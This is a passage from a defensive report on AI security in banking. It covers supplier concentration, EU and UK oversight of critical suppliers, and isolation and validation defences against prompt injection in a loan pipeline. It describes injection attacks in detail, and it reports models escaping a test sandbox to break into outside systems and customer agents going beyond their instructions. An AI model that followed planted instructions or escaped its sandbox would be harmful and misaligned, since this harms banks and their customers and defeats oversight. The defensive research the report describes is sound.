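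There is better evidence that development is getting cheaper and faster. Adrian and colleagues describe internal tests of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and withheld from general release. In those tests, the model found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and web browser, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. They also cite the security company CrowdStrike, which found that intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first compromised computer to others on the network, 65% less than a year earlier.

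Cheaper development makes large platforms more profitable to attack, but it also makes smaller ones worth attacking. If AI cuts the development cost in the example from $500,000 to $50,000, the threshold falls from 34 clients to four. The group would then have reason to attack a supplier with ten client banks, which it would previously have ignored. In May the IMF said that closed, industry-specific financial software was harder to target than open-source infrastructure, but it expected this advantage to erode quickly. A bank that chooses an obscure supplier to avoid attackers' attention may therefore get less protection from that choice each year.

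Attackers also don't need many victims if one is rich enough. In the example, if a success brought in $30 million, a single attempt would on average repay the whole development cost. Reuters' December 2, 2026 report, *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say*, mentions two recent thefts: $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and around €100 million from the French lender Crédit Mutuel Arkéa. Reuters doesn't attribute either theft to a shared platform. Concentration is one reason for an attacker to choose a target, but there is no good measurement yet of how much it affects that choice.

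### Three kinds of harm

Warnings about concentration often run together three harms that call for different remedies.

A platform with many clients may be a more attractive target and therefore more likely to be attacked. Better security can offset this by making attacks fail.

A platform can also be a single point of failure, because every client loses the service when it stops, whether or not an attacker caused it. According to Reuters, a Google Cloud outage in October 2026 affected several European financial firms for hours, and a Microsoft outage in November lasted 24 hours. *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026) covers the first annual report under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which sets rules for how financial firms manage technology risk. A third is a large share, but it includes failures of all kinds at all suppliers,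 so it doesn't isolate attacks or the largest platforms.

The third harm comes from identical weaknesses, which let one attack succeed against many banks while the platform keeps running normally. If 40 banks each run their own copy of the same open-weight model on their own computers, no single provider's outage can stop them all, but the same hidden instruction might work on all 40. Banks that instead rent 40 different models from one cloud company share the risk of an outage, but their models don't necessarily share a weakness.

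Identical weaknesses do not change the number of breaches to expect. If each of the 40 banks has a 2% chance of a breach in a year, the expected number is 40 × 2%, or 0.8, whether the risks are independent or completely shared. The distribution of outcomes is very different:

| Outcome in one year | Independent risks | One shared risk |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of breaches | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| No bank breached | 45% | 98% |
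| Five or more banks breached | 0.1% | 2% |
| All 40 banks breached | About 1 in 10^68 | 2% |

When banks' risks are independent, at least one bank suffers a breach in more than half of all years, but the others can go on lending. If all the banks share a single risk, there are no breaches in 49 years out of 50, and every bank suffers one at once in the remaining year. Real banks fall between these two cases because clients of the same platform set it up differently.

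A single bank faces a 2% risk in both columns, so it has little reason of its own to pick a less common model. If all 40 fail together, most of the cost falls on borrowers and the wider economy. Adrian and colleagues argue more generally that private firms' incentives to deal with cyber risk may be weaker than society needs.

A large shared platform also attracts more attacks, which raises each bank's 2% risk of a breach. If the extra attacks double that risk to 4%, the expected number of breaches rises to 1.6 in both columns.

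### Why a large platform can still be safer

A large provider can spread its security spending over more clients. A $10 million improvement costs $20,000 per client with 500 clients, compared with $250,000 per client with 40. Suppose this spending cuts the attack success rate on the large platform to 1%, while the rate on the small one stays at 2%. The criminal group from the example still prefers the large platform, where it expects to make $2 million, compared with $100,000 on the small one. The large platform would have to cut the success rate to 0.62% to be no more profitable to attack than the small one.

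But the group's profit is a poor guide to one bank's risk. If the group attacks both platforms, a client of the large one is half as likely to suffer a breach as a client of the small one. The small platform is safer only if the group decides that $100,000 is too little to justify an attack.

A provider with many clients may also notice an attack sooner, because it sees early attempts against any of them. If it blocks the attack after 20 attempts, the group earns $300,000 on average and loses $200,000 overall, whether the platform has 40 clients or 500. The group's return then depends on how many attempts it makes before the block, so its best response is to attack every client at once. The IMF warns that attackers have the advantage because they can find and exploit a flaw faster than firms can patch it.

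A provider can most easily fix a flaw for every customer when it runs the software itself, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak. When banks install the software, each has to apply the update, and the slowest stay exposed. Denis Beau of the Bank of France has suggested that regulators could eventually set deadlines for security patches, Reuters reports.

Moving to smaller suppliers also has drawbacks. Adrian and colleagues note that financial firms in emerging and developing economies rely more on small vendors for custom-made applications, which can delay patches and leave systems exposed for longer. They also say the risk is mitigated because AI has limited effectiveness against custom-made systems, so they don't simply favour large or small suppliers. The Financial Stability Board is warier of specialised suppliers because their wider use gives attackers more ways in. It also accepts that relying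 on one provider can sometimes improve a firm's risk management and resilience.

If a bank uses several models instead, its risk depends on how it connects them. If two models each have a 2% chance of compromise and either one can reach the lending database, the bank's risk rises to almost 4%. If an attack must fool both models, for example because one drafts the request and the other checks it, the risk falls to 0.04%. The 0.04% figure assumes the models fail independently, which is doubtful. Most language models share the same basic design and at least some of the same web data, and the Financial Stability Board expects this to make their outputs more alike.

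A bank's models may all depend on one cloud company or on a single gateway like LiteLLM, in which case the bank has replaced a shared model with another shared component. A second supplier can still be valuable if the bank can switch to it in an emergency.

### What supervisors of critical suppliers can reach

Financial regulators have traditionally supervised banks and left them to manage their own suppliers, but the EU and the UK now also supervise some suppliers directly. Under DORA, which has applied since January 2025, three EU-level regulators can jointly designate a technology provider as critical to the financial sector and oversee it. In November 2025 they named 19, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, according to Reuters' *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry* (2025). They assess whether each provider has an adequate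 framework for keeping its services to financial firms resilient, according to National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*.

In the UK, the Treasury designates "critical third parties", and the Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA oversee them together. The Treasury named the first four, all cloud and technology companies, in July 2026. The five it added on November 17 include suppliers of market data, investment technology and payments (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*).

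| | EU, under DORA | UK critical third parties regime |
|---|---|---|
| Overseers | Three EU-level financial regulators | Bank of England, Prudential Regulation Authority, FCA |
| Designated by early December 2026 | 19 companies | Nine companies |
| Cloud and technology companies | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM and others | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle |
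| Other suppliers | London Stock Exchange Group and others | BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge, Form3 |
| Specialist AI developers | None | None |

Neither list therefore includes OpenAI or Anthropic. Marc Andries, who directs joint oversight under the EU's DORA, told Reuters in December 2026 that AI companies were interested in joining the regime and would probably meet the criteria in future, but he gave no timetable. Patricia Dunne of Ireland's central bank expected an AI company to be on the list "sooner rather than later". In the UK, Parliament's Treasury Committee has said the government may need to designate specific AI firms as their use in finance grows, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime*. The government expects the number of designations to stay small.

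Some designated companies do supply AI. Google develops its own models, and the big cloud companies rent out other developers' models along with computing power. A bank whose loan pipeline uses one of these models has a designated supplier, but the model itself may not be supervised, because UK oversight applies only to the services that regulators consider systemic.

Within that scope, the UK regulators can demand information and set and enforce rules (National Law Review, *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System*). The companies must test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents (Verdict, *UK to regulate major cloud firms to boost financial system resilience*).

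Regulators have less control over companies based abroad. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, report that the EU's list includes some European subsidiaries, but that regulators could still have limited control over cloud providers. A disruption at one of these companies could cross borders within minutes, and UK and EU regulators signed a memorandum in January 2026 to cooperate on oversight (*UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU*, Insurance Journal, 2026).

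Both regimes mainly address the single point of failure. They may also reduce identical weaknesses, to the extent that they push a supplier to find and fix flaws in the services it runs, but they do much less about weaknesses outside those services. When 40 banks download the same open-weight model, no provider runs it for them, and the volunteers or small companies behind many software packages are unlikely to be designated.

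A supplier could probably meet its resilience duties even if its model followed an instruction hidden in white text in an applicant's PDF, because the service would still be running normally. Under the UK regime, banks remain responsible for managing the risks from their suppliers, whether or not those suppliers are designated as critical.

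## Isolation: limiting what a compromised component can reach

A bank therefore needs its own protection that still works when the model follows the white text in an applicant's PDF. Isolation provides this by limiting what the model can read, reach or change. Suppose the tool at step 5 can raise a credit limit by at most £20,000, and the bank's systems accept no more than 50 such changes a day. An attacker who fully controls the model can then add at most £1 million of credit a day.

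Training a model to ignore injections works differently. The expected loss from one attack is at most:

p × H

Here p is the chance that the attack deceives the model, and H is the most harm that a deceived model can do. Training lowers p, and isolation lowers H. A bank can work out H from a complete list of the model's permissions, but it can only estimate p from tests, and attackers can try attacks that the tests left out. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran 949 test attacks on GPT-5.5, and none succeeded. They still warn against treating the model as immune, because participants in a large public competition found injections that worked on every leading model tested.

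### Five layers of isolation

A bank can isolate a pipeline at several points, and each one contains a different mix of the three kinds of insertion.

| Layer | Prompt injection | Spurious data | Code insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate contexts | Keeps the instruction away from the model that can act | No effect | Helps only where a model would have written the code |
| Restricted tools and credentials | Limits what a deceived model can do | Caps the loss | Limits what the code can use |
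| Network limits | Stop stolen data from leaving | No effect | Stop stolen data from leaving and commands from arriving |
| Sandbox for generated code | Helps only where the instruction leads to code | No effect | Contains the code |
| Separate test systems | Protect live records during tests | Protect live records during tests | Contain code that runs before release |

In the loan pipeline, the model that receives the applicant's accounts also writes the database query. The bank could instead have one model read the accounts and return a few figures, and another write the query without seeing the PDF. Separate contexts also stop an injection from having repeated chances to work. In *AGENTSYS*, Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested undefended agents on AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated office and banking tasks. In four-step runs, an injection that arrived at the first step succeeded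 60.5% of the time, compared with 15.4% at the second and 5.9% at the third. They attribute the difference to the agent processing the injection again at every later decision.

Restricting tools and credentials, such as by using a read-only database role, is the most familiar layer. It matters even more for inserted code, which can use any password on the computer without deceiving a model. Firms often overestimate how well they have done this. In *AI Security in Financial Services*, a post from the security firm NCC Group, Brauchler (2026) says the firm's assessors regularly find supposedly sandboxed AI systems that share infrastructure with other services, store credentials for internal systems and have broader permissions than they need. He gives no counts, and his firm sells such assessments, but a bank that calculated H from the intended permissions would get the wrong value in every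 such case.

Network limits are meant to block the last step of many attacks, which is sending out the stolen data. Limiting a server to an exact list of approved addresses would have stopped the LiteLLM malware from sending out the stolen passwords, however genuine the destination looked. A bank can enforce such a list only on its own network, so the list could not have stopped ShadowLeak, which ran on OpenAI's servers.

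A sandbox for model-written code should have no passwords, no network access and only the files that the code needs. In such a sandbox, the chart code in Vanna could have stolen little. The same setup works for opening an unfamiliar model file. Sandboxing does little to prevent the misuse of permitted functions, as Tallam and Miller (2025) point out in *Operationalizing CaMeL*. If a system is allowed to send email, an injected instruction can still make it send confidential data in a plausible message.

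The bank can try a new package or model on a separate test system that holds invented customer records and no live passwords. A malicious pickle file would then run its code there. Code that waits for a particular date could still pass the test and move into the live system.

### How CaMeL works

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Google DeepMind published in 2025, combines separate contexts with control over each tool call. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its parts:

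1. A planning model receives the trusted request and a description of the tools. It writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python, before any outside data arrive.
2. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. It stores each result in a variable, and the planning model never sees the contents.
3. When a step requires understanding untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to a reading model that has no tools. The plan specifies the form of the answer, such as a number or an email address.
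4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and with who may read it. It also tracks which values depend on which others.
5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tags on the values in that call and allows or refuses it. Each policy is a short Python function.

The plan may contain branches, and untrusted data can determine which one runs, but the data can't add branches or tool calls to the plan.

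Suppose a credit officer asks for a memo on application 88 from customer 4471, and for a limit of £200,000 if the company's cash covers its repayments at least 1.25 times. The planning model might write this, in simplified form:

```
accounts = read_pdf(application=88)
figures  = reading_model("Find cash and repayments", accounts, form="two numbers")
loans    = get_loans(customer=4471)
news     = search_news(customer=4471)
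policy   = get_policy("small companies")
memo     = reading_model("Draft a credit memo", figures, loans, news, policy, form="text")
save_memo(application=88, text=memo)
if figures.cash / figures.repayments >= 1.25:
    set_limit(customer=4471, amount=200000)
```

The outcome then depends on what the attacker is trying to change.

| Attempt | Result |
|---|---|
| A hidden line in the PDF asks for a limit of £2 million | Fails, because the amount comes from the officer's request |
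| A hidden line asks for other companies' loans | Fails, because the plan fixes the customer number |
| A hidden line in the PDF asks for a favourable memo | Fails, because only two numbers pass from the accounts to the memo |
| A hidden line in a news story asks for a favourable memo | May succeed, because the reading model drafts the memo from the news |
| A false cash figure lifts the ratio above 1.25 | Succeeds |

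The third result depends on the plan passing only numbers. A useful memo would probably quote some of the wording in the accounts, so the plan would have to pass text as well, and the hidden line could then reach the memo.

The tags aren't needed to stop any of these attempts, but they would be if the plan also emailed the company's accountant a list of the company's existing loans to confirm, using an address taken from the PDF. A hidden line could get the reading model to return the attacker's address instead, and the plan would run exactly as written but send the list to the attacker. The tags record that the list came from the bank's lending records and that only bank staff and the customer's registered contacts may read it, so a policy can block sending it to any other address. The policy would also block an email to the real accountant if their new address appeared only in the PDF.

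Nikolaou and colleagues add a check on the plan before any of it runs. Their software converts the plan into a map of its possible states and tests it against rules about order, such as requiring an officer's approval before any limit changes. If the plan breaks a rule, the software returns the offending sequence to the planning model for another attempt.

### What CaMeL achieves on AgentDojo

Three research teams tested CaMeL on versions of AgentDojo in 2026. Wen and colleagues used the standard attack. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) left out the office tasks and had a language model rewrite each injection over six rounds, based only on which earlier attempts had worked. Peters-Gill and colleagues divided each set of tools among several agents.

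| Study | Model | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 63.5% | 30.0% | 30.7% | 0.0% |
| Ma and colleagues | GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 8.7% | 1.8% |
| Ma and colleagues | DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 89.5% | 38.6% | 16.5% | 0.5% |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
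| Peters-Gill and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

In the AutoDojo tests, no attack on the banking tasks got past CaMeL with any of the five models, although the rewritten injections succeeded 67% of the time against an undefended GPT-4o-mini. Rewording an injection doesn't help much against CaMeL because the planning model never receives the injection.

Isolation greatly reduces the share of tasks completed, but the loss appears to shrink as models improve. Tallam and Miller give CaMeL's completion rate as 67% in 2025. With Claude Fable 5, isolation lowered the rate only from 91.1% to 84.4% on the 45 tasks that the model didn't refuse. The model refused more than half of all the tasks even with no attack present, perhaps because it recognised a well-known security test. The trend isn't consistent, though. On a second benchmark, about industrial equipment, isolation lowered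 Fable 5's completion rate by 21 percentage points and GPT-5.5's by five.

In the GPT-5.5 row, CaMeL lowered task completion by 13 points without improving measured security, because no attack in the test worked on that model even without CaMeL. A bank would be accepting lower completion in exchange for a limit on what attacks that nobody has tried yet could do. That seems worthwhile for a tool that moves money, but harder to justify for one that summarises research.

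Peters-Gill and colleagues attribute most of the failed tasks to CaMeL fixing its plan before it reads any data, when the need for another step sometimes becomes clear only partway through a task. A fixed plan can also continue with the wrong data. When an agent couldn't find records for the requested dates, it sometimes returned records for nearby dates, and the plan used them without detecting the mismatch. In the loan pipeline, this could produce a memo based on last year's accounts.

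The loan pipeline should lose less than these averages suggest, because its steps run in the same order for every applicant. A programmer could write the plan once, test it and do without the planning model. Tallam and Miller recommend something similar, storing plans the firm knows are safe and reusing them for common requests.

CaMeL also adds delay and maintenance work. It needs two models, which Tallam and Miller say roughly doubles the number of model calls. They estimate a delay of more than ten seconds when the reading model processes ten emails, though they based this on speeds that OpenAI published for GPT-4. Programmers also have to describe exactly what each tool returns, because the planning model has no access to the output, and someone has to keep a policy up to date for every tool. At a bank with hundreds of internal systems, the policies could easily become inconsistent.

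#### Gaps in the bound

CaMeL's guarantee depends on its interpreter tracking every way one value influences another. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical treatment of such systems, identifies influences that the interpreter misses. For example, a plan might set a company's risk to "normal" and change it to "high" if the accounts show a loss. If the applicant conceals the loss, the change never runs, and "normal" keeps its trusted tag even though it depended on what the applicant wrote.

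Another gap appears when several CaMeL agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected a coordinator, an agent that queried a database of job applicants and an agent that sent messages, then planted an instruction in the database. The instruction did not change the first two agents' plans, but the coordinator included the database text in its request to the messaging agent, whose planning model treated the whole request as trusted. The messaging agent then emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. The theft from Grok's wallet worked in much the same way.

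Peters-Gill and colleagues argue that this weakness affects almost any group of such agents that reads untrusted data, however well each one is protected. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, makes agents pass instructions and data to each other separately, and the interpreter blocks any instruction that contains text from a tool. Average attack success across five models fell from 0.2% to zero. GPT-5.5's completion rate fell further, to 66.0%.

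*INFUSE* (2026) provides some evidence against this type of isolation. It tested a simplified gate that restricts the commands agents send to a computer's operating system. The gate follows CaMeL's principle of deriving the permitted actions from the trusted request alone. Across five models, it did not clearly reduce successful attacks, whereas a model trained to resist injections did better than the version without that training. The paper limits its conclusion about the gate to its own adaptation, which left out CaMeL's interpreter and reading model. A bank that also leaves out these components may get the same result.

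### AgentSys and later designs

AgentSys, published by Wen and colleagues in February 2026, separates contexts without fixing the agent's plan in advance. Before calling a tool, the main agent declares which fields it expects back, such as a name and an email address. A temporary worker agent reads the tool's output and returns those fields, and the system discards the worker's context. If the worker tries to call a tool that could change something, another model checks the call against the user's request without seeing the untrusted output. If that model refuses the call, the system removes passages that look like instructions and lets the worker try again.

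With GPT-4o-mini, AgentSys completed 64.4% of AgentDojo tasks, slightly more than the undefended agent. Wen and colleagues suggest that the shorter context helped the main agent focus on the task. The attack success rate was 0.78%. Separate contexts alone cut that rate from 30.7% to 2.2%, while the other two safeguards together, without separate contexts, left it at 8.6%.

AgentSys completes about twice as many tasks as CaMeL with this model, but it limits injections less strictly. Its main agent accepts any well-formed result, including text fields that can contain an attacker's words, and the check on tool calls doesn't cover the main agent. An injection that got past the worker would therefore reach a model with tools. For the loan pipeline, the bank could remove much of this risk by accepting only numbers from the accounts.

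*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) also lets the agent choose its own steps, and checks where the values it uses come from. A model that sees only trusted information sets a rule for each sensitive value, such as the amount of a new credit limit. Before a tool runs, ordinary software looks for that exact value in the sources the rule accepts. These can be the user's request, the user's protected records or a sender the user named and the system can authenticate. A limit of £2 million that appears only in the applicant's PDF would fail the check, however the PDF worded the request.

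On AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks, ROPE reduced attack success against GPT-4o-mini from 49.6% to 0.3%, but also reduced task completion from 46.7% to 36.7%. In the AutoDojo tests on AgentDojo, the same model completed 59.6% of tasks with ROPE and 26.3% with CaMeL, but 4.4% of the rewritten attacks got past ROPE and none got past CaMeL. Some researchers worked on both ROPE and AutoDojo, so an independent comparison would be useful.

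*CapLite* (November 2026) is designed for small models. It combines a fixed plan with protection for the values in each call, and it doesn't rely on a model to write the program or the policy.

### A false figure passes through perfect isolation

Suppose the company has £0.9 million available for repayments of £0.8 million, a ratio of about 1.1, but its accounts falsely state that it has £1.2 million available. In the CaMeL plan, the reading model correctly extracts 1.2 million. This is a number, as the plan requires, and its tag correctly identifies the applicant as the source. The interpreter calculates a ratio of 1.5 and raises the limit, even though every component has worked as the bank intended.

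The tags can't help, because the bank expects the applicant's accounts to come from the applicant. The bank could adopt a stricter policy that blocks any limit change that depends on the PDF, even through a condition. But the pipeline could then never raise a limit based on a company's accounts, which is the task the bank built it for.

In many financial tasks, the user names the action but leaves a detail to something the agent reads. Ma and colleagues put 11 of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks in this class. One asks the agent to pay a bill in a file, so whoever wrote the file determines the amount and the payee. ROPE's scope excludes attacks that only mislead the user through the agent's reply, such as a false figure in a memo that a credit officer trusts.

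Isolation still limits the loss. If the maximum increase is £20,000, the false figure costs the bank at most £20,000 on that application instead of £200,000. The bank has to compare the figure with something the applicant didn't write to find out that it is false.

### What banks were doing in November 2026

Reuters reported, in the story carried by the Hindustan Times, that several large and mid-sized US banks have tightened the limits on their own agents in response to the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. In that incident, OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into outside systems. Reuters relied on unnamed sources but said how many supported most of its claims.

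| Limit on the bank's agents | Sources | What it could mean for the loan pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Keep them away from critical systems | Four | The model reaches lending records only through one narrow tool |
| Give them fewer credentials and permitted activities | Two | The tool's password works for credit limits and nothing else |
| Keep test environments apart from daily operations | Two | A new model practises on invented applicants |
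| Keep passwords and records out of their reach | One | A deceived model can't delete the evidence of a changed limit |
| Limit how long they work | One | A run stops after a few minutes |
| Limit how much work they do | One | The tool refuses the 51st change of the day |

These limits fit the layers described above, but they don't all address the same danger. A time limit would restrain an agent that keeps probing for a way around its restrictions, as the OpenAI models did, but it would do little about an injection in a PDF, which may need only one tool call. Credentials matter in both cases, and banks are also working out how to detect an agent that has started using an employee's login, since it would have the employee's permissions instead of its own.

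One source told Reuters the episode showed that written instructions alone may not stop an agent from taking unwanted actions, which is the basic case for isolation. Many banks already had such restrictions before July and tightened them afterwards, according to cash.ch's *Insider*, a German version of the Reuters report. In June 2025, PYMNTS's *Banks Adopting AI Agents After Seeing Benefits of AI Chatbots* reported that the US bank BNY had agents for fixing software weaknesses and validating payment instructions, neither with broad access to company-wide information. JPMorgan Chase planned to decide its agents' access case by case.

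The Reuters story is better evidence of what banks worry about than of how well they are protected. It names no bank that has adopted a particular limit, and nobody has published a test of one. The sources said no bank had suffered an incident like Hugging Face's. Brauchler's account of sandboxes that keep their credentials dates from June, before the tightening, so it may describe the problem the banks have since been trying to fix.

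### Agents that belong to customers

Some customers give an outside agent their bank username and password and ask it to manage their account. The bank can't choose that agent's model, see its context or restrict its other tools. The agent could read an instruction on a web page and later follow it inside the customer's account, and the resulting payment might look to the bank like any other.

Large US firms have mostly responded by blocking such agents. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* lists restrictions at JPMorgan Chase, Morgan Stanley, Citigroup, Bank of America and the broker Charles Schwab. At Schwab, according to its chief executive Rick Wurster, the number of attempts blocked each week from major agents was in the "tens and twenties". Axios reported that some agents had gone beyond their users' instructions but didn't confirm any financial losses.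 Morgan Stanley said it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms.

Two of the firms offer or plan more limited access. Citigroup lets approved open-banking providers retrieve information through controlled, read-only connections. Schwab is developing connections that would let outside AI tools see balances and do research but not move money. It intends to build them on MCP, the standard also involved in the Cursor attack. The protection would come from the permissions Schwab sets, because MCP doesn't make a connection read-only.

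Read-only access prevents unwanted transfers through that connection, even if an attacker has completely deceived the customer's agent. An injection could still get the agent to email out the account balance, much as agents leaked personal details in the experiments by Alizadeh and colleagues. The bank's network limits would not stop such a leak, because the agent runs on someone else's computer.

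## Checking data before the model reads them

Isolation limits the loss from a false figure or a hidden instruction, but it doesn't keep either out of the pipeline. Validation means checking data, model output or a proposed action against a stated rule or an independent source before using it. A bank can start with the incoming data, asking four questions about each document before the model at step 4 receives it. A document that passes one of these checks can easily fail another.

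| Question | Hidden instructions | False data | Harmful files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sent it? | Only if someone other than the named sender added them | Only if someone other than the named sender added them | Yes, if the publisher is unknown or the file has changed |
| Does it have the expected form? | Catches invisible text and anything that doesn't fit a field | Catches impossible values only | Often, by rebuilding the file |
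| Is it true? | Only if they changed a figure that the bank compares | Yes, if an independent source exists | No |
| Does it contain instructions? | Often, but not reliably | No | No |

### Who sent it?

A digital signature is a code that the sender's software calculates from a file and a secret key. The bank checks it with a matching public key, and the check fails if even one character of the file has changed. If the applicant's accountant signs the accounts, someone who breaks into the applicant's email can't alter them without the bank noticing. But a dishonest applicant can sign false accounts, and the signature will still be valid.

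Signatures are more useful for software, because the bank can refuse any package or model file that the expected publisher didn't sign. But anyone who steals the publisher's key can sign malware with it.

A provenance record preserves information about where data came from after the bank receives them. FS-ISAC's *More Opportunity, Less Risk* (2025) recommends that financial firms keep an inventory of the origins of their data and tag sources, training data and output consistently. In the loan pipeline, a statement from the PDF would keep the tag "applicant's claim" when the bank files the memo. If a search retrieves the memo a year later, the tag would show both the model and the credit officer that the bank never confirmed the statement.

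Data from suppliers are harder to trace because the bank doesn't know their history before the purchase. FS-ISAC notes that a supplier may have used a language model to write part of a market report without telling the buyer. It also warns firms not to assume that approving a dataset for one use approves it for others. A news feed good enough for writing sales proposals may not be good enough for deciding on loans.

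### Does it have the expected form?

Some of the checks on form apply to the file itself. In file rebuilding, software opens an attachment on an isolated machine and copies the text, tables and pictures into a new file. It leaves out macros and scripts, so the bank doesn't have to recognise which ones are malicious. The new file may lose useful features such as spreadsheet formulas. It also no longer matches the sender's signature, so the bank has to check the signature before rebuilding the file.

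To find invisible text, software can compare the characters stored in the PDF with those it recognises in an image of the page. The applicant's white line appears only in the stored characters. The bank can't reject every file with invisible text, because scanning software often puts a hidden layer of text behind the picture to make it searchable. The bank could instead discard the stored characters and use only those recognised in the image, though this would introduce some recognition errors. The model would then receive roughly what a credit officer would see, including any instruction printed in ordinary black type.

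#### Passing on fields instead of text

A schema lists the fields that data must contain and the values each field may take. In structured extraction, one model reads the document and fills in the schema, conventional software rejects anything that doesn't fit, and only the fields reach the model that can take actions. The CaMeL plan used this method to extract two numbers from the accounts.

In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) permit four types of field: whole numbers, decimals, yes/no answers and choices from a fixed list. They tested the method on agents for shopping, scheduling meetings and fixing software bugs. In the shopping agent, the reading model turned each customer review into two whole numbers, one for how strongly it supported the product and one for how relevant it was. The attack success rate fell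 to zero for all three agents.

A schema for the applicant's PDF might look like this:

| Field | Permitted values | Value in the PDF | Could it carry an instruction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial year | 2025 or 2026 | 2025 | No |
| Cash available for repayments | £0 to £50 million | £1,200,000 | No |
| Annual repayments | £1 to £50 million | £800,000 | No |
| Revenue from largest customer | 0% to 100% | 60% | No |
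| Audited | Yes or no | No | No |
| Industry | One of 20 choices | Packaging | No |
| Directors' comments | Up to 500 characters | A paragraph about next year's prospects | Yes |

The hidden line that tells software to call the company low-risk would not fit in any of the first six fields. It would fit in the comments, so Jacob and colleagues don't allow free text to reach the acting model. They also restrict the length of lists, because a long list of numbers could encode a sentence. A single large number could do the same, so the bank should also limit the size of each number.

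If the bank still wants the comments, it could show them to the credit officer without passing them to the acting model, though the officer would then have to treat them as the applicant's words. It could also let the pipeline copy text that the acting model never reads, but an injection could still change that text, as with the news story in the CaMeL example. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes an injection that gets the reading model to copy private notes into a reply, which the fixed plan then sends.

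Even the number fields can be falsified. The hidden line might tell the reading model to report cash of £1.8 million, which is a permitted value and gives a ratio of 2.25. Structured extraction then limits the attacker to passing on a false number rather than an arbitrary instruction. The false £1.2 million that got past CaMeL also fits the schema, and Jacob and colleagues exclude false inputs from the attacks their method is meant to stop.

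### Is it true?

To find the false £1.2 million, the lender needs a source that the applicant can't write to. If the company already banks with the lender, the payments in and out of its account are a good source. Suppose the lender estimates from them that the company has about £0.9 million of available cash. Conventional software could compare the two figures and send the application to a credit officer when they differ by more than, say, 15%. The same comparison would catch the £1.8 million figure, but it wouldn't show that a hidden instruction had caused the error.

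A 15% limit lets a careful forger add 14% without being flagged, but a very tight limit would flag many honest companies. Accounts often record a sale before the customer pays, so even an honest company's figures rarely match its bank payments exactly.

Sources that look independent may share one origin. A public register of company accounts usually holds what the company filed, and five newspapers may have copied one press release. To confirm the food company's contract renewal, the bank should phone a number from its own records, not one printed in the PDF. Nobody outside the company can confirm some claims, such as a forecast of next year's sales, so the pipeline can only mark them as unconfirmed and leave the credit officer to decide how much weight to give them.

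### Does it contain instructions?

A detector is usually a small language model that scores how closely text resembles an injection. Its developers train it on ordinary text and known attacks, and software blocks any text that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but blocks more harmless documents. PromptGuard, a free detector from Meta, works this way. Another detector, DataSentinel, instead tells a model to repeat a secret code and ignore the document. If the model fails to repeat the code, the document probably contains an instruction that the model followed instead.

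A filter deletes the suspicious passage and passes on the rest, which is more useful than rejecting the whole document when forty pages of accounts contain one malicious line. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a filter from a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*. They took 19,000 examples of a task with accompanying data, inserted an instruction from another example into the data, and trained the model to return the data without it. They also included untouched examples so the model would learn to leave clean data alone.

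DataFilter receives the user's task along with the data, because some commands are legitimate content. A to-do list is full of them, and an agent may need to read it. When the researchers trained a version without the task, it stopped every attack on AgentDojo, but only by deleting everything that looked like an instruction. With the task included, DataFilter did much better than the detectors at protecting a GPT-4o agent:

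| Defence | Highest success rate of four attacks | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5% | 81.4% |
| PromptGuard | 35.7% | 71.1% |
| DataSentinel | 36.7% | 36.6% |
| PromptArmor, which asks GPT-4.1 to find the injection | 2.5% | 72.2% |
| DataFilter | 1.2% | 79.4% |

Across three benchmarks, DataFilter cut attack success from over 40% to about 2%. It added less than $0.0005 and 0.6 seconds per task.

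Because the filter writes the document out again, it could introduce errors. Early versions sometimes made up a continuation after deleting an injection, so Wang and colleagues added training examples that end abruptly to discourage this. In a set of accounts, an invented figure could be worse than a missed injection. The bank could use conventional software to check that the filter has only deleted text.

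#### FinVault: attacks on financial agents

AgentDojo consists mostly of office and travel tasks. *FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from cases of financial misconduct. Its 31 scenarios include approving personal loans, assessing insurance claims and reviewing transfers abroad. Each has a working database, permission checks and an audit log, so the researchers could judge an attack by what the agent did as well as what it wrote.

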